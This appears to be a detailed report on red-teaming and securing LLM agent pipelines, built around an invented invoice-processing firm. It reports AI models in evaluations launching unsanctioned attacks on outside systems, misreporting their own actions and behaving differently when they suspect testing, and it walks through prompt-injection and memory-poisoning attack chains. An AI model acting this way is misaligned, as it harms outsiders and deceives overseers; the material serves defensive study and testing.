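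Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, edited it, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25. The instruction helped greatly, but a 12% failure rate is too high to protect outsiders. A rule in the prompt, where operators would normally put it, might work better than one in a summary.

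Technical barriers can fail too if nobody checks them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, all in evaluations from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Before the first attack, a team should therefore try to connect to outside systems from within the copy and confirm that the attempts fail.

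AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, after AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the evaluations. The Australian government's guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends a threat model that covers how the agent under test could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also calls for short-lived credentials and a rehearsed emergency shutdown, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

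The firm's assistant is less dangerous than an agent built to hack, but testing it needs the same kind of protection. The copy has no working bank token, its mail server delivers only to test mailboxes, and its network allows connections only to the model provider and the vendor's test system. One person watches the runs and has practised stopping them. Afterwards the team deletes the copy's memory so that no false account number reaches the live system.

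The safest option is to simulate the agent's whole environment. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models generated the entire scenario, so no action could reach the real world. But a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments for this reason. They suspect Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Such mentions generally correlate with not attacking.

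That evidence concerns harmful acts that a model starts on its own, and obedience to hidden instructions may not change in the same way. Still, the firm should avoid obvious signs of a test, such as an empty drive or a merchant called Test Supplier 1. An intake agent that refuses a doctored invoice because the setting looks like a test may still accept one in normal operation.

### From single boundaries to long chains

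The team first probes one boundary at a time. For example, it can send the payment agent a message in the intake agent's format, with an account number that isn't in memory. If the payment agent pays, the firm depends entirely on the intake agent to catch false account numbers. The team then disconnects the payment agent and tests the intake agent with doctored PDFs. These probes are quick to repeat, and any failure they expose is easy to explain because few components are involved.

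The team then combines steps across tools, agents and sessions. One chain at the invented firm covers a month, which a simulated clock shortens to minutes. In the first week, an email leads the intake agent to save a harmless-looking note about a merchant. In the third week, a file on the drive appears to confirm the note. At the end of the month, a genuine invoice arrives, and the team checks where the money goes. This kind of failure depends on memory persisting between the steps, so a team that resets the copy after every email, as is convenient for single probes, will miss it. The team can write its chains by hand or generate them from a graph such as AgentFlow's.

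Another set of probes targets the code that carries out the model's requests. A model can produce a malformed tool call by accident or because an attacker has influenced it, and the harness has to handle the call safely in either case. The team sends the copy's bank tool negative sums, missing currencies and amounts just above and below 5,000 euros. It also sends "4.900", which a German reader would take as 4,900 euros and a British reader as 4.90 euros. The team then interrupts the connection after a transfer and checks whether the harness sends the payment again.

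These are traditional fuzzing tests. They need no language model, so a computer can run thousands of them in a few minutes, and a failure is usually easy to reproduce. They can expose mistakes that a reviewer overlooked in the code behind the 5,000-euro limit, or a gap in the rule itself. For example, the harness might accept two transfers of 4,900 euros for one invoice of 9,800 euros. Each is under the limit, so no clerk sees either.

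### People and automated attackers

Microsoft's team could no longer test everything by hand as the number of products grew, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that supplies collections of prompts, converts them into other forms, runs multi-step attack strategies and scores the responses. Some strategies are adaptive, revising each attempt based on the target's last reply. Automation also makes it practical to repeat an attack many times, which is necessary because a model that ignores a hidden instruction once may follow it on the next run.

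PyRIT, however, was not designed to test whole pipelines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that the toolkit does not natively model an agent's state, authorisation or tool execution. Any memory or permissions mentioned in a PyRIT test are part of the simulated conversation, and no real control enforces them. To learn whether money moves, and not only how the model talks about payments, the firm's team would have to connect PyRIT to the copied harness and write its own checks on the simulated bank.

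Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to choose which risks matter, design attacks on the whole system and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. At the firm, a program can produce 500 variants of a doctored invoice overnight. Someone who has worked in accounts payable will know that an angry reminder on the last day of the quarter gets less scrutiny, and will suggest trying one, which the program can then vary too.

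### Judging success by what changed

The assistant's reply is poor evidence of what the assistant did. A model may request a transfer and then report that it refused the invoice, or confirm a payment that the harness blocked. In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models tested frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people.

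The team therefore compares the copy's state before and after each run, checking the bank ledger, supplier register, memory, outgoing mail and approval queue. These four invented runs show how the text and the state can differ.

| Assistant's reply | State after the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it rejected the invoice | 4,900 euros in the attacker's test account | Attack succeeded |
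| Confirms payment to the new account | No new transfer in the ledger | Attack failed, but the reply is false |
| States that the invoice needs approval | No transfer; a request is waiting for the clerk | The agents failed, and the outcome depends on the clerk |
| Confirms payment to the usual account | Correct transfer; a false account number in memory | No loss yet, but next month's payment is at risk |

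The criterion has to be precise enough for a program to check. The attack counts as a success if the bank ledger after the run contains a new transfer to an account that was not in the supplier register before the run. The team has to use the earlier register because the attack may have added the false account to the later one. The team also runs each invoice without the hidden line. If the assistant still sends the money to the wrong account, the cause is an ordinary bug rather than the attacker's text.

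This criterion would miss the dishonest merchant from the supplier register, whose account number is genuine. Catching that case requires a second check that flags payments on orders without a recorded delivery. Success criteria can therefore have the same gaps as security policies, and the same people may overlook the same harm in both, so someone should also read a sample of the runs that the program marked as failed attacks.

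### Traces

The ledger shows that money moved but not why. To find out why, the team needs a full trace of the run: every text the model received, every output, each tool call with its arguments, its response and whether the harness allowed or blocked it, and everything the agents read from or wrote to memory. The trace also records the versions of the models, prompts and tools. A second run with the same invoice may turn out differently, so the trace may be the only evidence of how a particular failure happened.

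*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a record decision–action lineage. It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effect, with a separate entry for every handoff between agents.

A trace that includes the handoffs between agents can help the firm find the right fault to fix. Suppose a trace shows that the intake agent detected that the account number on an invoice differed from the one in memory, but sent the payment agent only the new number. Without the trace, the firm might rewrite the intake agent's instructions to make it look for mismatches, which it already does. The fault is in the message format, which has no field for a warning.

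Traces are useful only if the team can find and search all of them. Anthropic first looked for incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts from other evaluations where Claude also turned out to have had access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

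The trace should include any reasoning the model writes out, but the absence of written reasoning proves little. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models explicitly considered possible harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Traces also contain whatever the agents read, which can include personal data. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers see the unredacted transcripts of the July incident.

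### Triage, repair and regression tests

After the attacks, the team ranks its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness and the impact. At the firm, for example, a stranger (actor) might hide a line in an invoice (technique), so that the intake agent saves an unverified account number (weakness) and the firm pays the stranger every month (impact). The firm would rank this first because the attacker needs only an email address and the loss repeats. A double payment after a broken connection ranks lower because the merchant will usually return the money. An attack that requires a login to the shared drive ranks between the two, and its exact place depends on how many people have a login.

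An attack that rarely works can still be severe. The team's hidden line worked in 12 of 200 attempts, and a stranger can easily send enough mail for some attempts to succeed.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The firm's developers could add a sentence to the prompt that forbids saving new account numbers from mail, which is quick but doesn't enforce the rule. They could instead have the harness require a clerk's confirmation, which takes the clerk time.

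The red team then retests the repaired copy by repeating the original attack, trying variations in case the repair blocks only one wording, and processing a batch of genuine invoices to check that the assistant still pays them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, and they recommend several rounds of attack and repair, which they call break-fix cycles. At the firm, the new approval step might produce so many requests that the clerk starts approving them unread, so the next round should include a false request during a busy afternoon.

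Each successful attack also becomes a regression test, which the firm reruns whenever it changes a prompt, a model, a tool or the harness, to check that the old fault has not come back. The test consists of the doctored invoice, the starting state of the memory and drive, and the criterion for success. The firm also needs to run the tests on a schedule, because Kraishan and Chen and colleagues found that outside tools can change without their users doing anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation of PyRIT describes how to build such tests into the automated checks that developers run before they release new software.

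One run is enough for a regression test of the 5,000-euro limit, since the same code gives the same answer each time. A test that involves the model needs many runs. An attack that still works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Saved attacks also become outdated, because a new model may resist the wording that worked against last year's model but follow a different wording. Testers therefore still need to develop new attacks in addition to running regression tests.

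### Published checklists

The best-known published structure for such exercises is in the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote with the OWASP AI Exchange, a software-security community. The guide sorts its tests into twelve categories, and an online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists all twelve. The right-hand column applies the categories to the invented firm.

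| Category in the guide | A test at the firm |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Can a mail get the payment agent to exceed its permissions? |
| Checker out of the loop | What happens to large payments when the clerk is on holiday? |
| Critical system interaction | Little to test, since the firm's agents control no machinery |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Does a hidden line in an invoice redirect the intake agent? |
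| Hallucination exploitation | Does a purchase order that the model made up reach the payment agent? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | What else could a thief do with the bank token? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Does a false order on the shared drive lead to a payment? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Does a false account number survive until next month? |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Does the payment agent act on a forged message? |
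| Resource and service exhaustion | Does a huge PDF stall the assistant at the end of the month? |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Does anyone notice if the PDF reader's behaviour changes? |
| Untraceability | Can the firm reconstruct from its logs why a payment went out? |

The guide divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. It leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO, a separate Alliance framework, so a team using only the guide still has to work out who its attackers are and which parts of the system they can write to. The guide has no separate phase for retesting, although the Alliance's later report describes it as a move from isolated assessments towards continuous testing.

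A list of categories helps a team that would otherwise concentrate on hidden instructions and forget the logs or the clerk's holiday. Microsoft's method of starting from impacts helps with harms that fit no category, such as the dishonest merchant's invoice, which manipulates no agent. A team working through the twelve categories could easily miss it, while a team that began by asking how the firm might lose money might well try it.

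## The case for assuming that both will miss something

Some practitioners start by assuming that some faults will survive both analysis and red-teaming. Somebody at the invented firm may think of the dishonest merchant, but neither the analyst nor the red team will think of every trick. The firm can still limit how much money any trick could move. These practitioners would have it set that limit first, then use analysis and red-teaming mainly to check that the limit holds.

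### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The idea comes from research on industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1979 position paper on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which describes two properties of risky systems. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly changes others, so people have little time to step in.

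*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Such accidents are "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, though they may be rare. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management failures, so a firm that never updates its mail server cannot excuse a theft as a normal accident.

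A double payment would be a better candidate at the firm. The bank connection drops just after a transfer, so the harness never records it. A minute later the merchant's automatic reminder arrives with a new reference number, and the intake agent treats it as a new invoice. The firm pays twice before anyone has opened the mail.

Perrow's remedy was to build systems from modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Where that was impossible and the potential damage was catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants, he wanted people to abandon the system.

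Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's account of complexity and coupling but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They object that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, loosen its coupling or limit the consequences of failure. They can limit the consequences without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

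Dulac and colleagues also separate safety from reliability. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced false landing signals, and the software shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the spacecraft crashed. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and nobody can establish it by examining a single valve or agent. In STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, engineers identify constraints the whole system must meet and then check what enforces them. At the firm, one such constraint might be that money goes only to accounts a clerk has confirmed, no matter which agent makes a mistake.

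This also explains why a backup may help less than it seems to. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. A second language model that checks the first one's work has a similar weakness if both read the same invoice, since one hidden line could mislead both. A payment limit in ordinary code doesn't read the invoice, so that line can't mislead it.

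Perrow's theory concerns accidents, whereas prompt injection is deliberate. But attackers look for the interactions that designers overlooked, which strengthens the case for limits. Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe*, which also covers terrorism, argues for making targets smaller as well as protecting them.

### A weakness without a complete repair

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* is the most direct statement of this view for language models. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote it, and the NCSC published it in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never interprets the input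 as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives one text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, whether the preceding text came from the firm or a stranger. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise the firm's instructions or by marking which passages are data. But David C thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He also advises against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

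David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Designers should assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and constrain those tools with ordinary code. He cites CaMeL's separation of plan and data as an early example. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A paper merchant cannot order transfers from the firm's bank account, so under this rule a model that had just read the merchant's mail could not order them either.

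If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, David C concludes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison had already called the most dangerous design the "lethal trifecta", an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to make it send the data out.

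Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state matters to the firm because a thief can take its money without leaking any data. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the operator must have another reliable way to validate them.

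In Meta's example, an email assistant receives spam with a hidden instruction to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property breaks the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

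Both of the firm's agents break the rule. The intake agent reads email from strangers (A), searches the shared drive (B), and writes to memory, answers merchants and sends files to the PDF vendor (C). The payment agent has B and C, and although it never opens an email, it also has A because the intake agent's messages contain text from the emails. Dividing the work between two agents does not help while free text can pass from one to the other.

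### The firm's permissions, one by one

The firm's assistant needs all three properties to do its job, but the firm can narrow each permission. In the second column of this table, we assume that an attacker fully controls the agents' output.

| Permission | What an attacker could do with it | Limit in code | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier mail | Give the agents instructions | None, since the job requires it | Nothing |
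| Send files to the PDF reader | Pass other documents to the vendor | Only the attachment that has just arrived | Rereading old invoices |
| Search the shared drive | Collect competitors' prices | Read-only access to purchase orders | Help with invoices that need other files |
| Write to memory | Save a false account number | Account numbers come only from the supplier register, which a clerk maintains | Automatic updates when a merchant changes banks |
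| Reply to merchants | Send the collected prices out | Fixed templates, to registered addresses | Answers to unusual questions |
| Message the payment agent | Pass on hidden instructions | An order number and a warning flag | Explanations in free text |
| Transfer up to 5,000 euros | Repeat the transfer all night | One payment per order, to a registered account, and 15,000 euros a day in total | Prompt payment on busy days |

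The last row has the largest effect on the possible loss. The original limit applies to each payment, so 40 false invoices for 4,900 euros could cost the firm 196,000 euros in one night. With the daily total, the harness stops after three such payments, or 14,700 euros. If a clerk checks the ledger every working morning, a weekend still allows three days of losses, or 44,100 euros. The firm could reduce that loss by suspending payments on Saturdays and Sundays. Delaying each transfer by a day would loosen the coupling further, because the clerk could cancel a payment before it left the bank.

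These limits also apply to the dishonest merchant. He can still collect money for paper he never delivered, but only once per order and within the daily total. The limits cap the firm's loss even if nobody there foresaw his trick.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this quantity an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the firm, this would mean having the bank enforce the daily total, if the bank offers that service, so that the total holds even if an attacker takes over the harness.

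A spending limit doesn't prevent every harm. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from revealing a price to a competitor, which can't be undone the way a mistaken payment sometimes can.

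Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK moved in the same direction in May 2026, when they issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one scenario, which is close to the firm's, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

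The agencies describe agent systems as often "tightly coupled", which is Perrow's term, and recommend system-theoretic analysis, the tradition to which Leveson's work belongs. Their closing advice, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out the firm's payment agent, whatever limits the firm imposed.

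### Red teaming as reassurance

People who favour limits also worry that an exercise that looks successful will give its audience false reassurance. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and a group of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They compared some uses of red teaming to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

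The exercises had little in common. Many had broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, to encourage testers to explore widely. But crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to stay with the risks that were easiest to trigger, so more complex ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and there were no standards for what a developer should disclose. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the public discussion of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to solve the problem. They did not reject the practice, but proposed a list of questions for each exercise, including which version the team attacked, whether its resources matched a real adversary's, and who was responsible for the repairs.

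Their evidence dates from the chatbot era, and some of it no longer describes the best practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged the scepticism in 2025 and responded with case studies of attacks on whole products. AISI and Anthropic published run counts and detailed accounts of the July 2026 incident, much more than most of the six earlier exercises disclosed. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that most efforts focused too narrowly on flaws in models, and in May 2026 the six agencies called the relevant standards immature.

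The same thing could easily happen at the firm. A team with two days would probably send many invoices with hidden lines, because they are quick to make, and skip the attack through memory, which takes a month. If all 200 attempts failed, the finance director might raise the payment limit from 5,000 to 20,000 euros, and the exercise would have increased the possible loss. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar effect before the Challenger disaster, when confidence in a backup seal contributed to the decision to launch the Space Shuttle in cold weather.

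OpenAI's guidance suggests that an agent's powers are better expanded on evidence that its limits work than on a model's resistance to 200 invoices, which is evidence only about the model.

### Lost usefulness and tired approvers

The most common objection to limits is that they reduce the work an agent can do. The fourth column of the firm's table lists work that returns to people, and FIDES showed how many tasks a strict policy can block. Evoke Security (2025), a security company's commentary on the Rule of Two, makes the same complaint about Meta's configurations. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where approvals would be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards ungoverned tools. For example, a clerk who finds the assistant too restrictive might paste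 invoices into a personal chatbot account.

Defenders of limits can answer that the firm chooses how much risk to accept, and that a limit makes the choice visible. Writing about spaceflight, Dulac and colleagues argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if engineers had to resolve every uncertainty before operating them. Engineering alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is partly a moral and political question.

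Whether human approval can preserve both safety and usefulness depends on the approver's attention. Meta lists a user who blindly confirms a warning among the ways its rule can fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including human oversight that "saturates" because agents produce decisions faster than people can intervene.

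If the firm handled 120 invoices a day and a clerk spent two minutes on each, approvals would take four hours, nearly all of it on genuine payments. The clerk would soon learn that the right answer is almost always yes. Asking only about new account numbers and orders without a recorded delivery might reduce this to a handful of decisions. OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect and its destination, since the approver learns little from the name of a familiar service. For the firm, a useful prompt would show the old and new account numbers side by side, with the telephone number from the supplier register, because an attacker could have put a false number in the invoice.

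### Limits also need testing

A limit can fail if its code or configuration is wrong, so the third view still depends on the other two methods, but they become easier to apply. The firm can run a simple test based on David C's worst case by replacing both models with a script that requests the most damaging tool calls its authors can devise. The script doesn't have to persuade a model of anything, and its results are repeatable. An analyst can also read the limit's code for ways around it that the script did not try.

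Some faults appear only over time. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions once at startup and then rely on the stored answer. To test for this, the firm's team could remove a merchant from the supplier register and see whether the assistant still pays that merchant an hour later. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of permissions, because access to sensitive data may be harmless until someone adds a tool that sends messages.

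The team should also test the emergency stop. Stopping an agent may not cancel an access token it has already passed to another service, and cancelling the token does not stop work in progress, so the firm has to practise both. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

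Every new safeguard also adds a part that can interact with the others. Perrow warned that precautions can create new kinds of accident, and at Chernobyl the test of a new safety system helped to cause the disaster. The firm's daily limit of 15,000 euros has this weakness. On the last day of the month, a stranger could trick the assistant into paying several genuine orders early. No money would go to the wrong account, but the payments would use up the limit early in the morning and urgent invoices would have to wait. The firm could let a clerk override the limit, but an attacker would then have a reason to send the clerk an urgent request.

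## Do the two methods find different faults?

A firm needs to both read a system and attack it if each method reveals faults that the other misses, and it may then wonder how many faults both missed. If the two methods reveal the same faults, the firm can use whichever is cheaper. Researchers measured how much the methods' findings overlap on ordinary software years before language-model agents existed, and in 2026 they began to measure this on agents' add-ons.

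### Four techniques on medical-records systems

In 2011, Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams compared four techniques for finding vulnerabilities in two electronic health-record systems. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin and colleagues, 2013) added a third system. One of the four techniques was static analysis, in which a tool scans source code for suspicious patterns. The other three attacked the running software. In exploratory manual testing, people invent attacks as they go, which is close to what a red team does. In systematic manual testing, they write test cases from a list of security requirements and run them. Automated attack tools generate their own inputs without access to the source code.

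The four techniques found largely different vulnerabilities, and none found every type. Static analysis found the most coding errors, while systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, such as a function that should require a login but doesn't.

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two static tools, two automated attack tools, 131 systematic test cases and exploratory attacks by 62 students. The hourly rates in the last column come from a separate exercise, in which student teams tried all four techniques on parts of the system.

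| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Missed by the other three | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory manual attack | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

Of the 823 vulnerabilities that the static tools found in OpenMRS, only one was also found by another technique. All four techniques found that one, an error page that revealed details of the system. The three kinds of attack overlapped more. Of the 37 vulnerabilities that the systematic tests found, 26 were also found by another technique. So in OpenMRS, the results differed mainly between reading the code and attacking the program.

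The two methods found different faults even within a single type. Injection vulnerabilities let an attacker get the software to run text as code. In OpenMRS, for example, a tester could save a script in a field of a patient form, and the script would run when somebody opened the page. The exploratory testers found 119 injection vulnerabilities and the static tools found 58, with none in common.

The low overlap may partly result from how faults are counted. A static tool points to a place in the code, whereas a tester describes what happened on a page, so it can be hard to tell when both have found the same fault. Elder and colleagues at first counted three vulnerabilities on three pages that all came from one error in a shared search function, and they learned this only from people working on the repairs. But such mismatches would have to be very common to explain an overlap of one in 823.

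The severity figures depend even more on judgement. The static tools had rated 233 cases of weak protection against forged requests as serious. Elder and colleagues moved all of them to the less severe group, partly because an attack tool had given a similar fault a low rating. If they had kept the static tools' rating, static analysis would have found 375 of the more severe vulnerabilities, over twice as many as the exploratory testers. Elder and colleagues left 100 script injections in the more severe group because students had found them quickly, so an attacker probably could too. Both decisions are reasonable, but the claim that manual attack finds the worst faults depends on them.

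It also rests on unequal effort. Sixty-two people attacked OpenMRS by hand, while a few researchers ran the static tools and reviewed the output.

The two projects also differ on which technique is fastest. Austin and colleagues found that the automated attack tool was, with 71 vulnerabilities per hour in one system and 22 in another. Both kinds of manual testing found fewer than one per hour. Elder and colleagues found that such tools were the slowest technique in OpenMRS. They suspect that the earlier project counted every correct alert as a vulnerability. Their own attack tools produced 787 correct alerts, but these pointed to only 23 distinct vulnerabilities.

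Experience also affects the rates. With static tools, the researchers found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour, while the student teams averaged 1.17. The tools had also improved, since 98% of the static tool's alerts were correct in OpenMRS, compared with 2% to 26% in the three earlier systems. A firm therefore can't use either set of hourly rates to decide how to divide its security budget.

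These results apply fairly directly to an agent pipeline's harness, which is ordinary software, but they don't cover components whose behaviour depends on how a model interprets their instructions.

### Agent skills, first read and then run

An agent skill is such a component. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The invented firm might install one to handle customs forms. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has, so a malicious skill could reach the firm's shared drive and supplier mail.

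*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces. In the static phase, a language model read every file in a skill, and a few simple programs looked for warning signs such as hard-coded passwords. In the second phase, called detonation, an agent used the skill in an isolated sandbox that logged processes, tool calls and network traffic. For most skills, a different model then assessed the log. Like a red-team exercise, detonation depends on what happens during a run, but it is much more limited because nobody tries to provoke the skill.

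The researchers detonated all but three of the skills, regardless of what the static phase had found. Earlier projects had detonated only skills that already looked suspicious. One project collected 98,380 skills and detonated 4,287. This saves money but leaves unknown what detonation would have found in the skills that looked harmless.

Pandey and colleagues distinguished threat from exposure, which they call risk. A threat is evidence that a skill's author means harm. Exposure is how much damage the skill's access could allow, whatever the author intended. A well-meant customs skill that can read passwords and contact any website has high exposure but is not a threat.

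| Which phase flagged the skill | Threat | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Detonation only | 33 | 708 |
| Total | 336 | 3,339 |

The two phases flagged mostly different skills for threats. Static analysis flagged 303 skills and detonation flagged 44, but both flagged only 11 of the same skills. For exposure, both phases flagged 29% of the skills that either had flagged.

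Much of the difference follows from what each phase can observe. Detonation shows only what happens in one session. About half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but only one in twelve did so under observation. Some skills included a setup script that changes the agent's configuration, but their instructions never mentioned it, so the agent never ran it. Detonation is also poor at finding dependencies that could change later, because an outside package that does nothing harmful today leaves nothing unusual in the log. Static analysis reported unvetted outside components in 703 skills, and detonation reported them in one.

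Static analysis shows what the files would allow, but not where data goes once the agent starts working. Detonation found 730 skills with effects that spread beyond the component that caused them, while static analysis found 526. Reading the files also can't reveal what a remote service will return or how the agent will interpret a vague instruction.

The type of threat also affects which method finds it. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published attack tools, such as a security tester might use. A reader can recognise one from its description, but the log from a sandbox run may look harmless because running the tool need not harm the person who installed it. Whether such a skill counts as a fault depends on the marketplace's rules.

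### How far to trust the counts

Most skills ran only once, with no control run in which the agent did a similar task without the skill. Some of what the sandbox logged may therefore have come from the agent itself. In the smaller group that had a control, the agent used the shell and read environment settings every time, with or without the skill.

The labels also change from one scan to the next. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Most of the changes were in skills that had already looked suspicious and were close to the threshold. Part of the disagreement between static analysis and detonation must therefore come from this variation between scans.

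A larger problem is that nobody knows what share of the flags point to real threats, because human review of the flagged skills was unfinished. Detonation reported only three threat patterns, and two were already known to produce false alarms. Three of the five researchers work for the company that built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner.

### Estimating what both methods missed

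Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate a population from two incomplete counts. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 50 fish includes 10 marked ones. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up a fifth of the fish in the pond, which would then hold about 500. In general, if the first catch has n₁ animals, the second has n₂, and m animals are in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

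Software engineers have applied the same idea to faults, with two reviewers in place of the two catches. For the skills, static analysis is the first catch and detonation the second:

303 × 44 / 11 = 1,212 threats.

Since the two phases flagged only 336 skills between them, this would mean that 876 threats had escaped both.

But Pandey and colleagues also directly checked the skills that their scanner had classed as benign. Reviewers read every file in a random sample of 140 of these 5,971 skills and found no missed threats. By the usual statistical estimate, missed threats make up at most about 2.1% of the total, or roughly 125 skills. If 876 of the 5,971 had been threats, the sample should have contained about 20 of them.

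The two results conflict because capture-recapture assumes that the two catches are independent, which isn't true here. Independence means that a fish in the first catch is no more or less likely to be in the second. Static analysis and detonation look for different signs, so a threat that is obvious in the text may rarely show in a run. This makes the overlap small, which makes the estimate large.

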